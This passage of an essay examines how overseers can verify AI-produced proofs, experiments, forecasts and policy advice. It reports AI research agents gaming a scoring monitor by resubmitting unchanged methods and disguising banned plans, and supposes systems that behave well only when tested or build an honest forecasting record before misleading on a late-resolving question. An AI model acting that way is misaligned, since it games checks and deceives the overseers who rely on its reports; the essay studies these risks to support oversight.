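People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, this took little reading. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Experts had vetted that statement, and nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work because it existed before the proof.

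The statement fits on one line, but it depends on the definition of the zeta function. Textbooks often introduce it as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which has a value only where the real part of s is greater than 1. The function has no zeros there, so a formal statement restricted to that region would be easy to prove but irrelevant to the real problem. A reader therefore has to trace each definition back to ideas already known to be right, which is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

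A Lean proof can establish a theorem while the accompanying paper still needs a referee. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

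A proof can also establish less than its announcement suggests. OpenAI said in October that its models had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, the official problem description excludes such existence proofs unless they also establish further properties. Checking a proof in Lean can't settle this kind of dispute, because the disagreement is about which theorem people wanted proved.

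Formally checking a paper is still much better than leaving it unchecked. About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with some Lean code, and Xena notes that three of the papers without any have already been retracted because of a sign error.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. They also released a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Both prove the same theorems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge had acknowledged that much of the original was unnecessary.

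The length of a known proof is thus only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. "This statement has a proof of at most N symbols" is a typical NP claim, provided that the time allowed for checking may grow with N. But no computable formula limits N in every case, just as none limits the length of the record of a program that stops. An overseer who receives an enormous certificate can't tell from its size whether a short one exists. The overseer can reasonably ask the AI system to look for one, since the same checker can confirm that the shortened certificate is still valid.

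Lines of code are also a rough measure of checking time, because a single line can start a long automatic calculation. In five hours, Rubinstein ran the compact version through six kernels and compared the theorem statements.

The reduction is large but still not enough for human readers. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 24 working years to read, and the compact version about five weeks. Even someone who read every line might not understand the proof. Rubinstein is writing an explanation with the help of three AI systems, but the 265-page draft of November 22 still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he had presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. An overseer can accept the theorem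 without this understanding, but may need it to judge what else follows.

### Rerunning the code and repeating the experiment

An experimental result is a claim about the world, so no document can contain a complete proof of it. An overseer can instead get the data, the analysis code and a description of the experiment.

Rerunning the analysis is usually the check that takes the least work. If the code runs, it shows whether the published numbers follow from the data. Trisovic and colleagues (2022) automatically ran more than 9,000 files of code in the statistical language R from a public research archive. They found that 74% failed, and 56% still failed after an automatic clean-up. Even a rerun that reproduces every published number can't reveal a faulty instrument or invented data.

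Repeating an experiment provides new evidence, but may take as much work as the original. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without more information from the original researchers. After eight years, the team had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. In psychology, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies and found statistically significant results in 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals.

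A failed replication is also weaker evidence against a finding than a counterexample is against a mathematical claim. A replication designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five, and it may differ from the original experiment in a way nobody noticed.

Selective analysis is difficult to detect because every published step can be correct. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a researcher analyses the data in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one analysis looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher publishes only a significant one, readers can rerun it and get the same number, but they have no record of the other 19 analyses.

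Some journals deal with this by accepting a study's plan before anyone has collected the data. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of papers accepted this way supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers. The gap is large, though the two groups may have studied different kinds of hypotheses.

Research by AI systems is easier to track than research by humans, because overseers can automatically log every analysis and keep the log out of the system's reach. They would then know how many attempts preceded the result. Even with this log, honest analysts can disagree about which analysis is right, as they often do with policy data.

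### Whether a finding is real, new or important

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

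The claim that the DNA sequences exist was not in dispute. It is an existential claim, and anyone with the locations can check it by looking up the sequences in the databases. Testing whether the enzymes do what their resemblance to CRISPR suggests takes laboratory work, and as of early October their function was unknown.

No short piece of evidence can prove that nobody had found a result before, because that is a universal claim. A thorough search of published papers would have missed the Copenhagen team's work, which was unpublished. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports that Anthropic said it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. Outsiders would need the company's internal records to check this. Even then, a finding may be original without being first, because two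 groups can reach the same result independently.

A result's importance can take decades to become clear. Japanese researchers reported the unusual repeated sequences now known as CRISPR in 1987, but biologists didn't show how to turn the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA until 2012. An overseer who rewards an AI system only for important discoveries could not reliably tell at the time which ones qualify.

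### What peer review detects

Scientists leave many of these judgements to peer reviewers, who usually read a paper for a few hours without repeating the experiments. Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of several papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine errors in the first paper. As in the 2013 code-review experiment, nobody had optimised the work to get past the reviewers.

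The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its reviewing is. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 (26%) of them. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

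Leike cited the 77% agreement between committees in 2021 as evidence that evaluating research is feasible. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because selective conferences reject most papers. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers at random, they both accept about 6% and both reject about 56%, so they agree on about 62%. The real committees' agreement was only about 39% of the way from chance to complete agreement. Reviewers detect something about quality, but the 77% figure is much weaker evidence for Leike's argument than it first appears.

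Agreement between the committees also doesn't show that they were right, since they could share the same mistaken preferences. Cortes and Lawrence later followed up the papers from 2014 and found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Peer review is therefore more useful to an overseer for rejecting weak AI-written research than for choosing which result to rely on.

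### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Joe Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research compares three kinds of research. In "number-go-up" research, success means improving a score, such as the speed of an algorithm. "Normal science" uses experiments and established methods but requires more judgement. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, relies mostly on arguments that nobody can test directly.

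Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating the first two and thinks conceptual alignment research is the hardest part. Suppose an AI system argues that a training method will keep its successor safe even when the successor has a real opportunity to seize power. Experimenters can test the successor when it has no such opportunity, or only a simulated one. They can't safely give it a real opportunity, so they have to judge an argument about how its behaviour in the tests would carry over.

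Conceptual claims sometimes have short refutations. Philosophers had often defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper in 1963. In one of his cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. His belief is justified and true, but most philosophers agree that he didn't know it. They still haven't agreed on a replacement definition. Even the refutation relies on readers sharing a judgement about the word "knowledge", which no program could check for them.

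Carlsmith's response is to start with empirical research, which is easier to evaluate, and use the results to make AI systems trustworthy enough to help with the rest. Overseers can examine a system's reasoning as well as its conclusions, and test that reasoning on questions whose answers they already know. But a system that recognises these tests might reason honestly on them and misleadingly on open questions. The plan therefore depends on empirical research producing reliable ways to detect that difference.

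### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to automate the part of alignment research whose results can be scored. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and sharing the results.

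Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

*(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).*

For instance, a method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a geometric mean of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. An automatic check rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions.

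Chen and colleagues took several precautions against gaming. The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions. They had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, so they could not change the explanation afterwards. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The researchers also hid one further benchmark for each failure from the agents entirely.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. On the hidden benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations with Petri, an automated auditing tool, the trained models did better than the originals on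 almost every failure.

Twenty-eight alignment researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. The Petri audits are stronger evidence, since they played no part in selecting the methods.

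The agents sometimes exploited this noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a banned plan. None of the detected cheats became a reported method. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined system might leave fewer traces.

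In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for a weaker model using about 2,400 training examples, though both figures cover only the ten failures in the audit.

A high score doesn't prove that a model is safe. The benchmarks and audits only approximate behaviour in real use, and they have no benchmark for a failure that nobody has thought of. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, every score could rise without any change in how it treats real users. Hidden benchmarks make it harder to succeed by memorising particular tests, but they can't rule this out. The study also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

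### Research claims and the five conditions

| Claim | Stated criterion | Short evidence in time | Cheap check | Sound against selected answers | Covers what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This map is a counterexample, or this generator produced the seed | Yes | Yes | Yes, a short calculation | Yes | Yes, for the stated question |
| This formal statement is a theorem | Yes | Only with a formal proof, which may be long | Yes, for a computer | Yes, if the checker is correct | Only if the statement means what people intended |
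| This training method improves these scores | Yes | Yes, the trained model | Usually | Only in part, even with hidden tests | No |
| This experiment found a real effect | Usually | Partly, the data, code and logs | Rerunning is cheap, but repeating may not be | No | Depends on the purpose |
| This finding is new and important | Only in part | No | No | No | Yes, for deciding what to reward |
| This conceptual argument is correct | Rarely | Sometimes, if it is wrong | Often not | No | Often closest to what people need to know |

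As with code, an overseer can sometimes replace a claim with one that is easier to check. If an AI system provides only a paper reporting that a training method makes models more honest, the overseer has to trust the paper's experiments. If the system also provides the trained model, the overseer can run new tests on it that the system had no access to.

When an easier claim replaces the original, somebody still has to decide whether the two are close enough. In the study of automated alignment researchers, people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks that represented them. It is still a conceptual question whether good results on those benchmarks mean that a more capable model will be safe.

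## Can a forecast be checked before the event?

Suppose that in February an AI system gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, and a government must decide the same day how much to borrow. Anyone can look up the bank's decision by April, but that evidence doesn't exist in February, so the forecast fails the second of the five conditions. A theorem may have a proof that nobody has found yet, and an overseer can ask an AI system to look for it, but no search in February can find the bank's March decision.

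Even the April result will be weak evidence. A rate cut would favour a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance over one who gave it 30%, but only by a ratio of 7 to 3, and both had allowed for either result. An overseer has to score many forecasts to find out whether a forecaster deserves trust.

### How to score a probability

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The most common one is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives probability p, the score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

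A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by giving the probability they really believe. It is strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other answer. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true chance is q, the expected score is:

*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².*

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can change it. The second term is the penalty for error, and it is zero only when p = q.

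Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between p and y, and the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who answers 70% can expect a penalty of 0.42, while one who answers 100% can expect only 0.30. Training an AI system with this rule would reward it for overconfidence.

### How many questions does it take?

Suppose the true chance is 50% on each of a set of independent questions. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. One who always answers 60% scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.26. The second forecaster is expected to do 0.01 worse per question, but does either 0.09 better or 0.11 worse on any single question, so the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1.

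To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, an overseer needs about

*((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 28² = 784 questions.*

With 50 questions, the worse forecaster gets the better score about 24% of the time. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, from the forecasting tournament platform Metaculus, reports a similar result from a simulation, in which a forecaster whose answers were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

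Real questions are seldom independent. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox, and the answers all depended partly on how widely the virus spread. When questions come in groups of m, and the score gaps within a group have correlation r, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. For groups of 15 with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 5.2, so the overseer needs about 4,100 questions instead of 784. If all 15 answers in a group were always the same, the overseer would need 784 groups, or 11,760 questions.

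Metaculus gives related questions less weight because their answers are not independent. Its formula for logically linked questions, such as several thresholds for the same quantity, counts a group of 15 as 3.75 independent questions. Asking thousands of questions at once is only a partial remedy, since a single pandemic or war can affect most of a year's answers.

### Contradictions show up at once

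An overseer can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent without waiting for the outcome. If an AI system gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win and a 70% chance that someone else will, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and the pair is a certificate of that error.

A certificate can also prove that forecasts are consistent. Suppose the forecasts are 60% for rain on Saturday, 50% for rain on Sunday and 30% for rain on both days. The certificate is a list of weighted scenarios: rain on both days 30%, on Saturday only 30%, on Sunday only 20%, and on neither 20%. Adding up the weights gives back all three forecasts, which proves only that they could all be right together. For n consistent forecasts, n + 1 scenarios are always enough, so deciding whether forecasts are consistent is in NP. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete.

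In 2023 Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using such checks on AI systems whose answers people can't evaluate directly. They found that GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers even to simple pairs of questions. It also predicted sports records that got worse in later years, which is impossible.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They ran ten kinds of check on forecasters built on eight language models, using questions from forecasting platforms and others generated from news articles. They measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For example, if a forecaster gave each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader could sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1.

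The table shows the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that more consistent forecasters were always more accurate, in exact proportion.

| Check | Requirement | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
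| Conjunction | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and no less likely than their sum minus 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did very well, though picking the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters probably exaggerates its value. Stronger models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks together.

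A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still useless. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove one kind of contradiction, its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

A contradiction doesn't show which answer to change. Suppose the forecasts are 50% for the candidate and 70% for the rivals, but the true chances are 50% each. The nearest consistent pair is 40% and 60%. Switching to that pair reduces the total squared error but makes the candidate's forecast worse.

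In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) also found contradictions in a newer system, which combined GPT-5.1 with a search engine. Moving its answers to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, and having a language model reconcile them without special training made the score 4% worse. Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before adjusting it. This improved the score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% for a version that didn't see the reasoning. The gain came mostly from evidence about the world that the numbers don't contain.

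*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models already understood mutually exclusive and nested questions. This is compatible with the later result, because a model can understand how questions are related and still give conflicting forecasts when it receives each question separately. Asking separately is the better test for an overseer, because a system that can see all its earlier answers can make a misleading set of forecasts agree.

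### How good are AI forecasters now?

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to Metaculus, a typical forecasting tournament has about 50 questions, which is few enough for luck to play a large part. Three of the top five places are better evidence of skill than one win, but the systems answered the same questions and may have been lucky on the same ones.

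Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A deficit of 20 points means the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals', and a deficit of 0.26 means it was about 0.3% lower.

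Choosing the right bots still matters. A team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. It added that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. A system can be accurate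 by copying a good market, but an overseer could read the market price directly.

FutureEval avoids both problems because its professionals answer new questions each season and neither side can see the other's forecasts. Its results and the Cup's are together good evidence that the best AI systems now match top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

### Answers that leak into the test

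New questions take time to resolve, so developers often test forecasters on past events, using a system that is supposed to have no information from after a chosen date. This is called backtesting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak to the system.

The choice of questions can reveal an answer. Suppose a test in 2025 includes the question, written in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the test's date, and knows that every question already has a known answer, can work out that the answer is no. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

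Search engines can also reveal later information. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages carry an old date but have newer text, and today's ranking methods favour pages that later became important. A model may also contain information about events after its official cutoff date. Instructing it to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models can't reliably identify which of their information is too recent.

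Tests on future events prevent these leaks, but they can still reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and scores 0.25. Ten others each pick a winner and answer every question with 0% or 100%. Those who pick correctly get a perfect score of 0, and the rest get the worst possible score of 1. The lucky gamblers then top the ranking even though the scoring rule is proper, because a proper rule gives honest forecasters the best expected score, not the best chance of coming first. Testing the same forecasters over several separate periods would expose most of the gamblers.

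Paleka and colleagues argue that these flaws make a good backtest result hard to trust, though they did not show that any particular system had exploited the flaws.

### From next month to 2040

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July, describes a trial of an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch. The system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Nobody can score that forecast for more than a decade. Scoring it may be impossible even then, because the country has no routine survey of how many people catch colds, a limitation mentioned in the system's output. The forecast therefore has trouble meeting the first condition as well as the second.

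A good short-range record supports trust in such an answer to the extent that the two kinds of forecast have much in common. They seem to, since both require finding how often similar things have happened before, weighing conflicting evidence and avoiding overconfidence. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article, found that superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on about a million resolved questions from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied.

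The same study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, where an overseer would most want to rely on the average. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models recent news improved their forecasts in some fields and made them worse in others, partly because the models put too much weight on rumours and recent events. About a year ago, AI systems that did well on ordinary questions did significantly worse on conditional ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Weakness on conditional questions matters for policy advice, which depends on what would follow from a decision.

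Direct evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce, and no current AI system has a 25-year forecasting record. Tetlock and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where expertise had given no advantage at short range. A short-range record is therefore somewhat useful for identifying subjects where long-range forecasts might succeed.

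Forecasts of rare events are difficult to check even at short range. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to events that really have a 1% chance. This tenfold error could ruin an insurer, yet it adds only 0.000081 to the expected Brier score. Detecting it with the same power as before would take about 3,800 independent questions. With the logarithmic score, another proper rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about 2,100. Skill at predicting rare events is also hard to see in average scores. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but has no special knowledge of the others, gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One with no insight into the rare events and moderate skill on the rest gets a lower, and therefore better, score of about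 0.1.

If a system is honest, a record of accurate forecasts on hundreds of varied questions is a reasonable basis for trusting its forecasts on similar questions. The record gives weaker support for forecasts a few years further out, and little support for a claim about an unprecedented event. A system with its own aims is harder to judge, because it could forecast accurately on questions that resolve soon, build up an excellent record, and then mislead on the one question that won't resolve until after an irreversible decision. The overseer can't easily hide which questions resolve late, because a forecasting question has to include its date.

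Intermediate forecasts can shorten the wait. The system's 7% depended partly on whether a treatment would pass its final clinical trials and how many people would use it, and some of those questions should be resolved well before 2040. If the early results are unfavorable, a funder can stop paying, but the first payment still has to be based on the record and the argument.

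## Can policy advice be checked at all?

Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs €10, including €5 of tax, and an AI system advises the government to raise the tax to €6 to cut smoking. The advice depends on a forecast of how smokers will respond, a judgement about whose interests matter most, and facts and sums that an overseer can check in an afternoon.

### One recommendation in five parts

- Factual premises: the tax is now €5 a pack, and 20% of adults smoke.
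- Arithmetic: if sellers pass on the whole rise, the price goes up by 10%. If each 1% rise in price cuts sales by 0.4%, sales fall by 4%.
- Legal compatibility: the government may set this rate.
- A causal prediction: smokers will buy 4% fewer cigarettes than they would have bought without the rise.
- A ranking of outcomes by value: the gain in health matters more than the cost to people who go on smoking, many of whom are poor.

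The factual premises have certificates. The tax rate is in the published schedule, and the 20% comes from a survey that anyone can look up. Looking it up confirms only that the survey reported 20%. The figure could still be wrong, because some smokers may have denied smoking. AI systems are fairly good at extracting such facts. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) compared a language model's descriptions of policies with those of human survey participants. On average, the model matched the participants on at least one target group for 95% of policies, and on at least one policy instrument for 85%. One match out of several is an easy standard, but an overseer who doubts an answer can check it against the document.

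Recalculating a result can certify its arithmetic, but it can't determine whether the choices behind the calculation were right. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in an influential paper that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income shrank by 0.1% a year on average. In 2013 the graduate student Thomas Herndon examined their spreadsheet and found that one formula had left out five countries. He and two colleagues put the average at 2.2% growth, but the spreadsheet error accounted for only about 0.3 points of the difference. Most of the rest came from choices about which years to include and how to weight the countries.

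Legal claims resemble claims about bugs. A statute that caps the tax at €5.50 proves that the plan is unlawful, but "no law forbids this" is a universal claim. Where the law is unclear, the best evidence is a court ruling, which may arrive years after the decision. Scotland's parliament passed a minimum price for alcohol in 2012. The whisky industry challenged it, and the law took effect only in 2018, after the UK Supreme Court upheld it.

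### The outcome nobody observes

Let Y(1) be the share of adults who will smoke in 2028 if the tobacco tax rises, and Y(0) the share if it doesn't. The effect of the rise is Y(1) − Y(0). The tax will either rise or not, so nobody will ever observe both numbers. If smoking falls from 20% to 18% after the rise, the tax may have caused the whole fall, or smoking might have fallen to 18% without it. We can therefore check a forecast of the smoking rate in 2028, but we may never be able to check a forecast of the tax's effect.

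A randomised trial can check some policy advice by comparing groups. If a lottery decides which of 10,000 smokers receive a stop-smoking course, the two groups differ only by chance before the course begins. The gap between their later smoking rates estimates the course's average effect, with a calculable margin of error. The result covers those smokers, that version of the course and the length of the follow-up. A government can't use a lottery to decide which individual smokers pay a national tax.

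Researchers studying taxes usually rely on natural experiments, in which some places change a policy and others don't. Suppose one region raises its tax and smoking falls from 20% to 17%, while in a neighbouring region with no tax rise it falls from 19% to 18%. The estimated effect is

*(17 − 20) − (18 − 19) = −2 percentage points.*

This estimate is correct only if smoking in the first region would also have fallen by one point without the tax. Similar trends in earlier years make that more plausible but can't prove it. The estimate is also wrong if smokers in the first region start buying their cigarettes in the second.

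Even a well-run trial may be a poor guide to how the same policy will work on a larger scale. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) collected all 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", government teams that test small changes such as rewording a letter. The trials covered over 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the gap mainly to journals' preference for striking results, which small trials often produce by chance.

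A trial that tests a letter can finish within weeks, but effects on health or crime may take much longer to appear. The economist Chris Blattman ran a ten-year follow-up of a successful anti-violence programme. He writes on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results, that both the outcome and the experts' predictions surprised his team.

### Seventy-three teams with the same data

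Researchers can disagree about an effect even when they have the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The 161 researchers received immigration figures, along with survey data collected in 31 countries in up to five rounds between 1985 and 2016. Each team submitted a plan before running its models. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of the result, so nobody needed a striking finding to publish.

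Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and found it untestable with these data in 12.

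Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread with 107 features of the models and the teams. Model design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. A reader who knew a team's main methods, expertise and beliefs could hardly have predicted its estimates.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one, because they could choose among different measures of immigration and six kinds of social policy. Most estimates were close to zero, in line with the earlier study that was the teams' starting point, and much of the variation was between models from the same team. The data were also poorly suited to a causal question. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had wanted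 to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test.

Engzell's points make the results less alarming for social science as a whole. But a government that commissions one analysis still sees only one of the possible conclusions, as Breznau and Rinke describe. In a broader project reported by the University of Innsbruck, independent analysts reanalysed the data from 100 studies. Most reanalyses supported the original finding, but all the analysts reached the original conclusion for only about a third of the studies.

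Researchers also disagree about whether political views influenced the immigration results. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) finds that teams in favour of immigration estimated more positive effects on support for social policies than teams opposed to it. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reproduces the numbers but argues that a coding error excluded four teams whose results contradicted the finding. With those teams included, the ideological effect was no longer statistically significant. *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) denies any such error. Rerunning the analysis did not resolve the dispute because the two sides disagree about what the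 analysis should have been.

### AI analysts with opposite beliefs

With AI analysts, researchers can assign the beliefs themselves. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same immigration data, and also posed three other questions, including whether coffee is good for health. They asked each agent for a rigorous analysis, and its instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer. The agent then fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

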